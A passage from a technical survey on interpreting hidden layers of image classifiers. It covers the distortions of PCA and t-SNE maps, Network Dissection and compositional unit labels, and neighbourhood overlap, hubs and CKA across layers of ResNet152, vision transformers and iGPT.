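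Rendered data sets used to cover only a narrow range of objects. For *MAPS*, Galella, Wehrheim and colleagues (2026) collected 2,618 photorealistic 3D models covering 560 ImageNet classes, with separate controls for nine factors of camera, light and background. For 100 of the classes, they rendered 5,000 images of each model and measured how much each factor changed the score of the correct class relative to its strongest rival. Across the 20 networks they tested, greater camera distance was on average the strongest single cause of failure, and extreme camera elevations also caused errors. The experiment measured only the networks' outputs, so it doesn't show in which layer the errors begin. The renderer can also be used to study hidden layers, though its objects float alone on a plain background and it covers only about 13% of ImageNet's mammal classes.

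Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) proved in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that, under idealised conditions, a network's linear classifiers can work on unseen combinations of familiar concepts only if the network represents each image as a sum of one part per concept, with the parts for different concepts at right angles. They found that this structure partly holds in CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from captioned images, and in DINO, which learns from images alone. Models closer to this structure did better on unseen combinations. If the parts are at right angles, PCA can display each factor on its own axes, but a two-dimensional plot can show only two of those axes.

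### What a flat page must lose

Some shapes don't fit on a page even though they are two-dimensional. Background hue and camera direction are both circular, so varying them together traces out a torus, the surface of a ring. Galella and colleagues found that intermediate layers of several networks recover such a torus. A flat map has to cut or squash it, and either way some neighbours are misplaced.

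More often the problem is the number of dimensions. Aubry and Russell fed their networks 1,331 images of plain colour, which vary in just three ways (red, green and blue). The first two PCA axes of AlexNet's second fully connected layer gave something like a colour wheel. But it took about 20 axes to capture 95% of the variance, because the cloud bends and PCA has only straight axes to describe it with. For the styles of rendered objects in the same layer, the average was 97 axes. (These counts are different from the intrinsic dimension, which ignores such bending.)

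A two-dimensional drawing cannot always preserve the distances between images. Suppose four images each activate a different unit at strength 1 and leave the others at 0. Their vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0) and so on, and all six distances between them are 1.41. On a page, at most three points can be equally far apart. If the four dots form a square with sides of 1.41, the diagonals are 2, which falsely suggests that the images have opposites. If three dots form a triangle with sides of 1.41 and the fourth sits in the middle, it is only 0.82 from the others, which falsely suggests that its image is a typical case.

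It gets worse with more points. A layer with 1,024 units has room for 300 class centres that are all equally far from each other. Suppose someone draws them with the closest two dots 1 centimetre apart and the furthest two $D$ centimetres apart. Discs of radius half a centimetre around the dots don't overlap, and together they fit in a region at most $D+1$ across, whose area cannot exceed that of a circle of the same width. Hence

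$$300\cdot\frac{\pi}{4}\;\le\;\frac{\pi (D+1)^2}{4}\quad\Rightarrow\quad D\;\ge\;\sqrt{300}-1\approx 16.3$$

Among distances that are identical in the layer, the longest on the page is at least 16 times the shortest, whatever method is used to draw the map. A reader would naturally assume that dots at opposite edges represent unrelated classes and that adjacent dots represent closely related ones.

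### False clusters and hidden ones

t-SNE adds distortions of its own, and Bergam and colleagues trace the most striking of them to the formula for $p_{j|i}$. Add the same constant $c$ to every squared distance. Each exponential is then multiplied by $\exp(-c/2\sigma_i^2)$, above and below the fraction line, and the factor cancels. The probabilities stay the same and so do the possible maps.

If images are 1 apart within a cluster and 3 apart between clusters, adding 99 to the squared distances changes the distances to 10 and 10.4. The new data set has almost no clusters, yet t-SNE draws the same well-separated groups for both, because the added constant cancels out in its calculations. Bergam and colleagues built such a data set from real measurements of single cells, and its plot was hard to tell from the original's. The constant doesn't cancel exactly in UMAP, but UMAP produced a similar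 picture.

Whether this is a fault depends on what the map is used for. Adding a constant to all the squared distances is equivalent to giving each image an extra axis on which only that image is nonzero, much like independent noise. Ignoring such noise can be helpful, and the order of each image's neighbours is the same in both data sets. A t-SNE map can therefore be a fairly reliable guide to which images are near each other without showing how strongly the groups separate.

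When all the points are nearly equidistant, even the grouping of points into clusters on the map becomes arbitrary. Bergam and colleagues produced strikingly different t-SNE maps of 200 equidistant points by changing the squared distances between them by no more than about 1%. They chose the changes to produce those maps. Distances in real layers vary more, because the layers' intrinsic dimension is well below the number of images, but distances tend to become more alike as the dimension rises.

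A t-SNE map can also hide real clusters. Bergam and colleagues took 400 points from two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions and added one point at the overall mean. The added point became the nearest neighbour of most of the others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map, while the PCA map hardly changed. The added point is an artificial version of the hubs at layer 34 of ResNet152, so if a t-SNE map of a layer with such hubs shows no clusters, that would be weak evidence that the layer has none.

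A t-SNE map can hide outliers in a similar way. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE mixed the frauds in with the rest, while PCA kept most of the frauds separate. Bergam and colleagues also proved that no finished t-SNE map can show a single point extremely far from all the others, however far away it is in the data.

### Checking a map

The obvious precaution is to draw the map several times. *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles* (2026) combines many runs into one display that shows how reliable the position of each point and cluster is. On some data sets, the display reveals clusters and outliers that appear in some runs but not in others. On other data sets, the maps are extremely stable even though they are fitting noise, so agreement between runs is needed to trust a map but is not enough. The paper also cites criticism of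 a project to sequence a million American volunteers' genomes, which published a UMAP map coloured by self-reported race. The map's neat clusters were an artefact of UMAP, and the figure carried no warning of this.

*Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (2025) checks the graph of neighbours that the method builds before it places any dots. *Precision* is high if the links mostly join items of the same class, and *recall* is high if the items of a class have enough links between them. If a class with high recall appears in pieces, the drawing step must have split it. In one of two UMAP maps made with identical settings, but not the other, a second class lay in the middle of a class whose recall was high. This check needs labels, so it can't confirm that an unlabelled group is real.

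*Cluster and then Embed* (2025) proposes finding the clusters in the full space first and drawing them afterwards. The map then only displays groups that other evidence supports. This is probably the best use of t-SNE and UMAP for hidden layers, and density-peak clustering can find the groups.

Maps are also good for browsing, where a false lead wastes only the time it takes to look. In Rauber and colleagues' map of SVHN training images, only two images were misclassified, and one of them had the wrong label in the data set. They noticed the light and dark digits in the same way. PCA suits data that vary in few directions, such as images of one rendered car turned through a full circle, and it is the better choice for spotting outliers.

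## Labelling single units with pixel masks

Network Dissection (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) starts from a list of named concepts that people have already outlined in images, and finds the concept whose outlines best match the area where a single unit is active. With a map of a layer, by contrast, a person has to work out what the images in each group have in common.

### The Broden images

Bau and colleagues combined five existing collections of labelled images into one, which they called Broden ("broadly and densely labelled"). It has about 63,000 images and 1,197 concepts of six kinds:

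| Kind | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | 468 | 38 |
| Object | 584 | 491 |
| Part | 234 | 854 |
| Material | 32 | 1,703 |
| Texture | 47 | 140 |
| Colour | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to more than 1,197, presumably because some words belong to more than one kind. Labels for objects, parts and materials cover outlined regions, while scene and texture labels cover a whole image. A program gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. One pixel can have several labels. For example, a dark pixel that the original collection labelled "left front cat leg" is labelled cat, leg and black in Broden.

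### From a unit's map to a label

The procedure needs no training, only one pass of the images through the network.

1. Record the unit's map for every Broden image.
2. Pool the unit's activations over all positions in all images, and find the threshold $T_k$ that only 0.5% of them exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of the concept masks by bilinear interpolation, which fills the gaps with weighted averages of the nearest values. Each original value sits at the centre of the image patch it depends on.
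4. Keep the pixels where the enlarged map reaches $T_k$. These form the unit's mask $M_k(x)$ for image $x$.
5. Compare this mask with the mask $L_c(x)$ of every concept $c$, adding up pixels over the data set:

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums include only images with at least one label of the same kind as $c$. The unit takes the name of its best-scoring concept and counts as a *detector* if that score is above 0.04. To score a whole layer, Bau and colleagues count its *unique detectors*, which are the different concepts that have at least one detector in the layer.

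Suppose there are 1,000 images of 10,000 pixels each, or 10 million pixels. The unit's mask covers 0.5% of them, or 50,000. Lamps cover 100,000 pixels, and 20,000 of those are also in the mask. The mask and the lamps together cover 50,000 + 100,000 − 20,000 = 130,000 pixels, so the IoU is 20,000 / 130,000 ≈ 0.154. The unit counts as a lamp detector by a wide margin, even though 60% of its mask lies outside lamps and it misses 80% of the lamp area.

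The cut-off of 0.04 is much lower still. If a concept covers 50,000 pixels, an overlap of 3,846 is enough, which is less than 8% of the unit's mask. A randomly placed mask would share about 250 pixels with the concept and score 0.0025, so a score of 0.04 is far above chance, but calling the unit a "detector" overstates the match. The score also depends on the size of the concept. If sky covers 2 million pixels and a unit is active only on sky, its IoU is 50,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.025 and the unit fails. When a unit's mask covers 0.5% of the pixels, it cannot reach the cut-off for any concept that covers more than an eighth of them. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks, so comparisons between networks are more reliable than any single count.

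Network Dissection had people judge its labels for units in an AlexNet trained to recognise 205 kinds of scene. Among the units that people could describe, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels in the fifth convolutional layer but only 37% in the first. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the descriptions written by other people. The automatic labels come from the Broden dataset, which has few words for what the first layer responds to, such as edges at a particular angle.

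### Layers, architectures and training tasks

An extended account by Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, sorts these describable AlexNet units by the kind of concept they match:

| | First convolutional layer | Third | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 36 | 44 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 64 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 13 | 16 |
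| Object | 2 | 109 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 15 | 21 |
| Describable units, out of all units | 57 of 96 | 247 of 384 | 194 of 256 |

Units that match objects make up 4% of the describable units in the first layer and 59% in the fifth. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) found a similar progression in VGG-16, a 16-layer network. Units in its last convolutional layer matched 51 object classes and 22 parts, while units two layers earlier matched 28 object classes and 25 parts.

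Among networks trained on the same images, the last convolutional layer of ResNet-152 had the most unique detectors, followed by DenseNet-161, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. But that layer has 2,048 units in ResNet-152 and only 256 in AlexNet, so ResNet-152 has many more chances to match a concept. VGG-16 had the most unique detectors relative to its number of units. When Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units, the layer gained many more detectors and the network's accuracy stayed almost the same. Widening it further to 1,024 or 2,048 units added few new concepts.

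The training task also affects how many detectors a network has and what they detect. Networks trained on scenes had more detectors than networks trained on ImageNet's objects, plausibly because recognising a kitchen requires recognising several things in it. AlexNets trained without human labels, for example to solve jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, had many texture detectors and few object detectors. One trained to colour grey images had almost no colour detectors, as expected, since it never received colour as input.

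A network with more detectors isn't necessarily more accurate. Adding batch normalisation to AlexNet raised its accuracy from about 50.0% to 50.5% but greatly reduced the number of detectors.

### Rotating the axes

A layer may contain information about lamps without any single unit matching them. Earlier work had suggested that a random mixture of units was as easy to interpret as a single unit. To test this, Bau and colleagues took the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer and multiplied the vector at each position by a random rotation matrix $Q$, so that each new coordinate was a weighted mixture of all 256 units. The number of unique detectors fell by 80%, and by less with partial rotations.

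The rotation loses no information. If $g$ stands for the later layers and $r$ for the original vector, then

$$g(Q^{\top}(Qr)) = g(r)$$

so a network that first undoes the rotation gives exactly the same answers. Zhou and colleagues also retrained the later layers from scratch on top of the frozen earlier ones. Accuracy went from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original axes and to 51.7% with rotated ones.

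The axes of this layer are therefore special in a way that can't be seen from the network's accuracy. This is plausibly because the network sets negative values to zero separately for each unit, so training doesn't affect all directions alike.

Rotation leaves all distances between images unchanged, so a distance-based analysis of the whole layer would give the same results before and after, and would not show that four fifths of the detectors had disappeared. A layer with few detectors may therefore still group its images well by content. Bau and colleagues suspect that this happens with batch normalisation, which may make it easier for a network to rotate its axes during training.

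The test compares single units with random directions, which leaves open whether some other directions match concepts better. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025) searched for such directions in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence in Deep Vision Networks*. Their method divides the vectors at individual image positions into groups by direction, so that each position belongs to only a few groups. It uses no concept labels, but it does use the network's own later layers to favour directions that affect the answer. They then named the directions with Network Dissection. In the last convolutional layer of a ResNet18 trained on scenes, the results for 512 directions were:

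| Directions | Directions that pass as detectors | Different concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Single units | 414 | 204 |
| Principal components | 180 | 63 |
| Learned directions, two variants | 407 and 407 | 264 and 269 |

Single units do far better than principal components, which mostly matched textures. The learned directions include about as many detectors as the units do, but they cover about 30% more concepts because fewer of their detectors duplicate each other.

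### Concepts spread over several units

Network Dissection gives each unit at most one concept and looks for each concept in one unit at a time. Both simplifications can fail. Fong and Vedaldi (2018) addressed the second in *Net2Vec*, by learning a weight $w_k$ for every unit in a layer and predicting a concept's mask from all of them together:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\!\left(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\right)$$

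Here $A_k(x)$ is the map of unit $k$, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 where that map exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function $\sigma$ maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1, and a pixel belongs to the predicted mask if this value is above one half. The weights form a vector that represents the concept. Choosing a single unit is the same as setting all but one of the weights to zero.

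Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights on one part of Broden and scored them on another. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single unit for 91.6% of concepts in the first convolutional layer and 75.7% in the fifth. Most of the failures involved concepts with few training images or very small objects. In the fifth layer, the masks were best with about 8 of the 256 units for parts and materials, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Except for colours, a concept therefore usually needs several units but only a small part of the layer.

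Combining units raised scores five- to sixfold in networks trained without human labels, and two- to fourfold in networks trained with them. This suggests that networks trained without labels have fewer single-unit object detectors partly because they spread each object over more units, so counting those detectors understates what the networks encode.

The concept vectors can also be compared with one another. The vector for "dog" was closest to "cat", with a cosine similarity of 0.81, followed by "horse" and "muzzle" at 0.73. Because Fong and Vedaldi trained the weights on masks, a good score shows only that the layer contains information about the concept, not that it represents the concept explicitly.

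### Units that match several concepts

The opposite problem is a unit that is active on several different things. Mu and Andreas replaced the single label with a formula that combines concepts using AND, OR and NOT (*Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, 2020). For one unit of a ResNet-18 trained on scenes, the best single label was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A three-concept formula reached 0.12 and a ten-concept formula 0.17. The ten-concept formula included various pitches and courts but excluded football fields, so the unit responds to sports grounds in general, and the label "bullring" was misleading.

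There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends each with every other concept, and again keeps the best ten. Over the layer's 512 units, the mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. Part of this rise is automatic, since longer formulas can fit the same images more closely. Their inspection of 128 units is more informative. They judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination, while the other 31% were *polysemantic*, meaning that they were active on at least some unrelated concepts.

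A threshold at the top 0.5% also leaves out what a unit responds to at lower activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) therefore divides each unit's activations into several ranges and finds a formula for each.

Beam search can discard the beginning of the best formula. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, avoid this by calculating the highest and lowest IoU that any extension of a formula could reach. If the highest possible score of one formula is below the guaranteed score of another, the search can safely drop the first. With formulas of up to three concepts on Broden, beam search missed the optimal formula for 9% of units in a ResNet, 23% in AlexNet and 39% in a DenseNet. The loss in score was small. In the ResNet, for example, the optimal formulas raised the average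 IoU of the affected units from 0.073 to 0.077.

Beam search could return a formula with the same IoU as the optimal one but a different meaning. For one unit, it gave "(ball pit or flower) and not dining room", which suggests that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms. No image in the data shows a ball pit in a dining room, so the data do not support that reading. The optimal formula, "(flower and not dining room) or ball pit", does not imply it. Guaranteeing the optimal formula takes about 96 minutes of computation per unit on Broden, compared with about two minutes for a well-guided beam search.

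### Missing concepts and the cost of masks

A formula can only contain concepts that someone has outlined. Mu and Andreas found a unit labelled "cradle or autobus or fire escape" and saw from the images that it responds to vertical rails, for which Broden has no mask. A low score can therefore mean either that a unit has no clear meaning or that the list lacks the right concept. Adding concepts to the list is expensive because people have to outline them by hand.

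Some new concepts require no extra annotation. Massidda and Bacciu, in *Knowledge-Driven Interpretation of Convolutional Neural Networks*, linked Broden's objects to WordNet and built the mask for "animal" by merging the masks of dogs, cats and everything else below it in the tree. This turned 672 object labels into 1,177 concepts. In AlexNet, the merged concepts made up more than half of those that matched a unit by IoU. The method can only add concepts more general than the existing labels, so it can't derive "vertical rails" from "cradle".

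A trained segmentation model can draw the masks instead. The 2020 study of VGG-16 by Bau and colleagues used one that recognises a fixed list of 1,825 concepts, and set the threshold at the top 1% of activations. Open-vocabulary segmentation models remove the limit of a fixed list by marking whatever the user names in words, including things absent from their training labels. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used CAT-Seg, one such model, in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, and searched for formulas as before.

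The first test of the open-vocabulary masks used a ResNet18 trained on scenes, for which human masks exist. In the highest of five activation ranges, the mean IoU was 0.079 with the open-vocabulary masks, 0.070 with human masks and 0.065 with masks from a fixed-list model. In the lowest range, the scores were almost equal, at 0.212, 0.219 and 0.215 respectively. Each method's formulas are scored against its own masks, so a higher score doesn't show that the masks are more accurate. In the highest range, only 56% of the labels were the same with human and automatic masks. Some differences were trivial, such as "CD player" and "video player", but others were errors, such as labelling vertical tanks as arcade machines.

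The second test was a ResNet50 trained to tell bird species apart, for which the relevant human masks were not available:

| Source of masks | Mean IoU, highest activations | Relevance to the task, rated from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human masks on unrelated scene photographs | 0.052 | 1.51 |
| Fixed-list model on bird photographs | 0.029 | 2.59 |
| Open-vocabulary model on bird photographs | 0.077 | 4.30 |

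When tested with the scene photographs, some units of the bird network received labels such as "pool table", which shows how much a label depends on the test images. The fixed-list model gave labels such as "bird", which participants in a 100-person study rated as well aligned but not very relevant. The open-vocabulary model could name species and colours.

Using a segmentation model to make the masks also makes it easy to add a missing concept. One unit had a formula made of words such as "trade name" and "brand name", but its images suggested shops and shop windows. When La Rosa and Gilpin added those concepts to the list, the new formula included them and scored higher than the old one's 0.093. Adding an irrelevant concept does little harm, because the search leaves out concepts that don't improve the match. But someone still has to think of the right concept, and visual patterns remain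 difficult because segmentation models handle them poorly. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) names units in vision transformers without masks, using a model that compares images with text.

### Where in the image the concept sits

Analyses that treat each image as one point can show that a layer represents two photographs similarly, but not which part of the photographs is responsible. If a layer groups pictures of runways, the cause could be the aircraft or the tarmac. A unit's activation map shows where in the image the unit responds, so one can check whether those areas cover the aircraft or the tarmac.

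In the VGG-16 study, the training labels covered 365 kinds of scene, including airfields and runways, but no objects. Yet one unit in the last convolutional layer matched the outlines of airplanes, with an IoU of 0.09. Bau and colleagues then tested the unit on ImageNet, which has two classes of airplane. A threshold on its peak activation separated those two classes from the rest with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%, where guessing would give 50%, so the unit had not merely learned to recognise airfields.

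Maps can also separate several concepts in one photograph. The four units that mattered most for recognising ski resorts matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With these four units set to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where chance is 50%. This drop is evidence that the network uses these units to recognise ski resorts, which an IoU alone cannot provide.

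The positions are approximate. Fong and Vedaldi found that GoogLeNet's last maps, which have 7 × 7 positions, gave worse masks than VGG-16's, which have 14 × 14. They also found that an earlier GoogLeNet layer with 14 × 14 positions did better than VGG-16. Enlarging a map makes it smoother but adds no detail. A deep unit also responds to a large patch of the image, so a peak on an airplane may depend partly on the runway beneath it.

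*CoSy* (2024) points out that mask-based labelling applies mainly to convolutional units, because it needs an activation map for each unit. But vision transformers have a vector for every patch, and *CFM* (2026) uses these vectors to show where sparse features (learned combinations of units) are active in an image, down to single pixels.

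## Counting shared neighbours

Researchers can also use a layer's distances directly, without a drawing or a list of outlined concepts. For each image, they find the k nearest neighbours in the layer and count how many also appear on a second list. If that list contains the image's nearest neighbours in another layer, the count measures how similarly the two layers arrange the images. If it contains the other images of the same class, the count measures how well the layer groups images by class.

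### Two overlaps on six images

Doimo and colleagues record the neighbours in layer $l$ in a table $A^l$ with N rows and N columns. The entry $A^l_{ij}$ is 1 if image $j$ is among the k nearest neighbours of image $i$, and 0 otherwise. The *neighbourhood overlap* between layers $l$ and $m$ is

$$\chi_k^{l,m}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i,j}A^l_{ij}\,A^m_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only when $j$ is a neighbour of $i$ in both layers, so the formula gives the average fraction of neighbours that the layers share. For the *label overlap*, a table $G$ replaces $A^m$, with $G_{ij}=1$ if images $i$ and $j$ have the same class:

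$$\chi_k^{l,\mathrm{gt}}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i,j}A^l_{ij}\,G_{ij}$$

Take three dogs, A, B and C, and three cars, X, Y and Z. Suppose each layer has a single unit, so that each representation is one number, and let k = 2.

| Image | Early layer | Two nearest | Late layer | Two nearest | In both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (dog) | 0 | X, B | 0 | B, C | B |
| B (dog) | 3 | X, A | 2 | A, C | A |
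| C (dog) | 8 | Y, Z | 6 | X, B | none |
| X (car) | 1 | A, B | 9 | C, Y | none |
| Y (car) | 7 | C, Z | 15 | Z, X | Z |
| Z (car) | 10 | C, Y | 19 | Y, X | Y |

Four of the 12 neighbours in the early layer are still neighbours in the late layer, so the neighbourhood overlap is 4/12 ≈ 0.33. The label overlap rises from 4/12 in the early layer to 10/12 ≈ 0.83 in the late layer, where the two mismatches are C and X, which are next to each other on the border between dogs and cars.

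The neighbourhood overlap expected by chance is k/(N − 1). If two layers are unrelated, each of an image's k neighbours in one layer has this probability of being among its k neighbours in the other, because there are N − 1 other images to choose from. The label overlap expected by chance is the fraction of the other images that share the image's class, whatever the value of k. With six images, both chance levels are 2/5 = 0.4, so only the 0.83 is above chance.

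In the ResNet152 set-up, with k = 30, two unrelated layers would share 30/89,999 ≈ 0.0003 of their neighbours. The chance level for the label overlap is 0.003, the 0.3% given earlier. If the classes differ in size, the chance level is close to the sum of the squares of their proportions of the dataset. For ImageNet's animals and artefacts, with proportions of roughly 0.45 and 0.55, it is about 0.5.

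### The jump in ResNet152

Doimo and colleagues introduced the neighbourhood overlap and applied both measures to the layers of ResNet152. The label overlap stayed close to zero for most of the network's depth. After layer 142 it rose from 0.10 to 0.72 within about nine layers, so the average number of an image's 30 neighbours that shared its class rose from 3 to about 22. Even 0.10 is about 30 times the chance level, so the layers before the jump had already sorted the images slightly by class.

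The overlap between successive layers shows when the neighbours changed. The first layer kept only about 0.2 of the neighbours from the raw pixels. From there to layer 142, each layer shared about 0.95 of its neighbours with the next, and it took 20 to 30 layers to replace half of an image's neighbours. By roughly layer 34, almost none of the neighbours from the raw pixels remained. At layer 142, the overlap between successive layers dropped to 0.55.

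Doimo and colleagues compare this to nucleation. A liquid cooled below its freezing point can stay disordered until a few small crystals form. The crystals then grow, and for a time crystal and liquid coexist. They liken the slow exchange of neighbours up to layer 142 to molecules diffusing through the liquid, and the first images surrounded by their own class to the crystals.

The best support for the comparison is how the label overlap varies across individual images. At layer 142, most images had hardly any neighbours of their own class, but a small minority had many. At layer 151, some images had almost none, while others had almost only neighbours of their own class. The average therefore didn't rise through every image gaining a few matching neighbours at the same time. The comparison is still an analogy, since nobody has defined a temperature or an energy for the layers.

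Layer 142 is also where a block ends and the channels shrink from 14 × 14 to 7 × 7 positions. Doimo notes that neighbours change considerably at the other block boundaries too, so the shrinking probably accounts for part of the drop to 0.55. It does not explain the rise in label overlap well, because there was no such rise at the earlier boundaries.

Doimo found the late rise in ten convolutional networks, including DenseNets, VGG networks, GoogLeNet and ResNets other than ResNet152. The rise tended to be steeper and closer to the output in deeper networks.

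During training, the output layer's overlap with broad categories rose sooner than its overlap with specific classes. After the first of 90 passes through the training images, the overlap with the labels "animal" and "artefact" had reached 90%, compared with about 50% by chance. The overlap with the 300 classes grew mostly during the first 13 passes.

### Where order appears in other networks

The thesis gives label overlaps for several networks, all with k = 30 and 300 classes:

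| Network | Where in the network | Label overlap |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | Output | 0.37 |
| VGG19 with batch normalisation | Output | 0.80 |
| ResNet152 | Layer 145 | 0.2 |
| ResNet152 | Layer 148 | 0.5 |
| ResNet152 | Layer 151 | 0.7 |
| ResNet152 | Layer 153 (output) | 0.83 |
| Vision transformer, class token | Around block 12 of 24 | About 0.4 |
| Vision transformer, class token | Blocks 15 to 19 | About 0.58 |
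| Vision transformer, class token | End of the network | 0.75 |
| iGPT, average over positions | Layer 20 | 0.35 |
| iGPT, average over positions | End of the network | 0 |

The 0.72 in the 2020 paper is probably the value for layer 151, which the thesis gives as 0.7, and 0.83 is the value for the output layer two steps later.

Label overlap at the output does not reliably show which network is more accurate. VGG19 has a higher overlap than the vision transformer but classifies only 74.2% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with the transformer's 85%. The overlaps are measured on training images, which a network may separate better than new ones. An image can also lie on the correct side of a class boundary while many of its neighbours lie on the other side.

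In the vision transformer, the order starts building up early and rises gradually, with a flat stretch in blocks 15 to 19. This differs from ResNet152, but the two curves use different units of depth. One transformer block contains an attention step and two fully connected layers, so a few blocks already involve many operations. Part of the early rise may also reflect information arriving in the class token rather than the network computing it.

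iGPT never received class labels, but its label overlap at layer 20 nearly equals that of AlexNet's output. Valeriani, Doimo and colleagues (2023), in *The geometry of hidden representations of large transformer models*, measured three sizes of iGPT on a set of 90,000 images chosen in the same way. The peak was 0.15 for the model with 76 million parameters, 0.27 for 455 million and 0.35 for 1.4 billion, and in all three it came about 40% of the way through the network. Up to that point, successive layers shared about 0.7 of their neighbours, and afterwards about 0.9, until the neighbours changed rapidly again in the last layers.

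Valeriani and colleagues compare the large iGPT to an autoencoder, a network that first compresses its input into an abstract description and then reconstructs the input from it. This fits the training task, because the last layers need local detail to predict the colour of the next pixel, and the class of the pictured object is of limited use for this. Someone who looked only at iGPT's last layer would wrongly conclude that the network had learned nothing about object classes.

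### Hubs

The neighbour relation does not have to be mutual. Every image has exactly k neighbours, but it can appear on the lists of any number of other images. The number of lists that include image $j$ is

$$h_j=\sum_i A_{ij}$$

and its average over all images is exactly k. The largest hub at layer 34 of ResNet152, mentioned earlier, was on 75,663 of the 90,000 lists, where the average was 30.

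Some geometry explains how this can happen. Suppose that most images lie at about the same distance $R$ from the centre of the cloud, in many independent directions. Two such images, $x$ and $y$, measured from the centre, are nearly at right angles, so

$$\|x-y\|^2=\|x\|^2+\|y\|^2-2\,x\cdot y\approx 2R^2$$

Two images on a high-dimensional sphere of radius $R$ are typically about 1.41$R$ apart, but an image at the centre is only $R$ from each of them. The central image is therefore closer to almost every image than the other images are. Doimo and colleagues describe the middle layers as such a sphere, with very few images at its centre.

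To check the impression that the central images were simple, they computed each image's entropy,

$$S=-\frac{1}{3}\sum_{c}\sum_{v}p_{cv}\log_2 p_{cv}$$

where $p_{cv}$ is the fraction of pixels with value $v$ in colour channel $c$. An image of one uniform colour has an entropy of 0, and one that uses all 256 values equally often in every channel has an entropy of 8. The average entropy of an image's neighbours fell below the level for randomly assigned neighbours in the middle layers, most clearly at layer 34.

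Hubs can mislead in both directions. If two layers have the same hubs, their neighbourhood overlap rises even if the lists are otherwise unrelated. The expected overlap is then

$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_j \frac{h^l_j}{N}\cdot\frac{h^m_j}{N}$$

which reduces to about k/N when all images are equally popular. A single image on 84% of the lists in both layers adds 0.84 × 0.84 / 30 ≈ 0.024, some 70 times the ordinary chance level. Ten images that are each on half of the lists add about 0.08. Hubs therefore can't explain an overlap of 0.95, but they could explain much of an overlap of 0.1.

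Hubs can have the opposite effect on label overlap, making a layer look less ordered than it is. A hub belongs to one class, so when it appears in the neighbour lists of images from the other 299 classes, it takes a place that an image of the matching class might have filled.

Detecting hubs takes one line of code, since $h_j$ is a column sum of the neighbour table. A maximum far above k suggests hubs, and looking at the most popular images often reveals what they have in common. Deleting them and recomputing the neighbours shows whether the overlap changes. A stricter rule counts $j$ as a neighbour of $i$ only if $i$ is also a neighbour of $j$. A hub has only k neighbours of its own, so under this rule it appears on at most k lists.

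### Why centred kernel alignment shows gradual change

Earlier studies had reported that representations change smoothly from layer to layer. Many of them used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two layers through the similarities of all pairs of images. For each layer, one fills an N × N matrix $K$ with these similarities and centres it by subtracting the row and column means (and adding back the overall mean). Then

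$$\mathrm{CKA}(K_l,K_m)=\frac{\operatorname{tr}(K_lK_m)}{\sqrt{\operatorname{tr}(K_lK_l)\,\operatorname{tr}(K_mK_m)}}$$

The trace of $K_lK_m$ is the sum, over all pairs of images, of the product of the two layers' similarities. In linear CKA, the similarity of two images is the dot product of their vectors $x_i$ and $x_j$. In Gaussian CKA it is $\exp(-\|x_i-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, which is close to zero for pairs much further apart than the width $\sigma$. Like neighbourhood overlap, both forms stay the same when a layer's cloud is rotated or uniformly enlarged, provided that $\sigma$ in Gaussian CKA scales with the distances.

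In linear CKA, large groups that are far apart dominate the sum. For example, a layer with one unit might place 500 images of animals around −10 and 500 of artefacts around +10, with each image randomly offset by up to 1 in either direction. A second layer has the same two groups but new offsets. With one unit per layer, linear CKA is the squared correlation between the layers, here about 0.99. But with k = 10, the neighbourhood overlap is only about 10/499 ≈ 0.02, because an image's nearest neighbours in one layer are unrelated to those in the other. If a later layer sorted each group by class, linear CKA would hardly change.

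In ResNet152, linear CKA with the output rises steadily from the early layers on, while neighbourhood overlap with the output stays near zero until layer 142. Doimo attributes this difference to the broad separation between animals and artefacts, which begins well before the classes separate and is also present in the output.

If this is right, making CKA more local should bring back the jump. Doimo and colleagues tested this on 5,000 images, 100 from each of 50 classes, with the kernel width $\sigma$ set to 0.2 times the average distance to the nearest neighbour. Gaussian CKA with the output closely followed the neighbourhood overlap. They also tried widths from 0.1 to 2 times that distance and found that narrower kernels gave a sharper jump.

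Anyone repeating the test should leave out each image's similarity to itself. With a very narrow kernel, these self-similarities are almost the only nonzero entries in the two layers' similarity matrices, so both matrices approach the identity matrix and CKA approaches 1 whatever the layers contain.

The two measures are therefore compatible. Linear CKA is suited to finding when the broad layout of the data begins to resemble the output, and neighbour counts to finding when individual images first have the right neighbours.

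### The number of neighbours and the difficulty of the data

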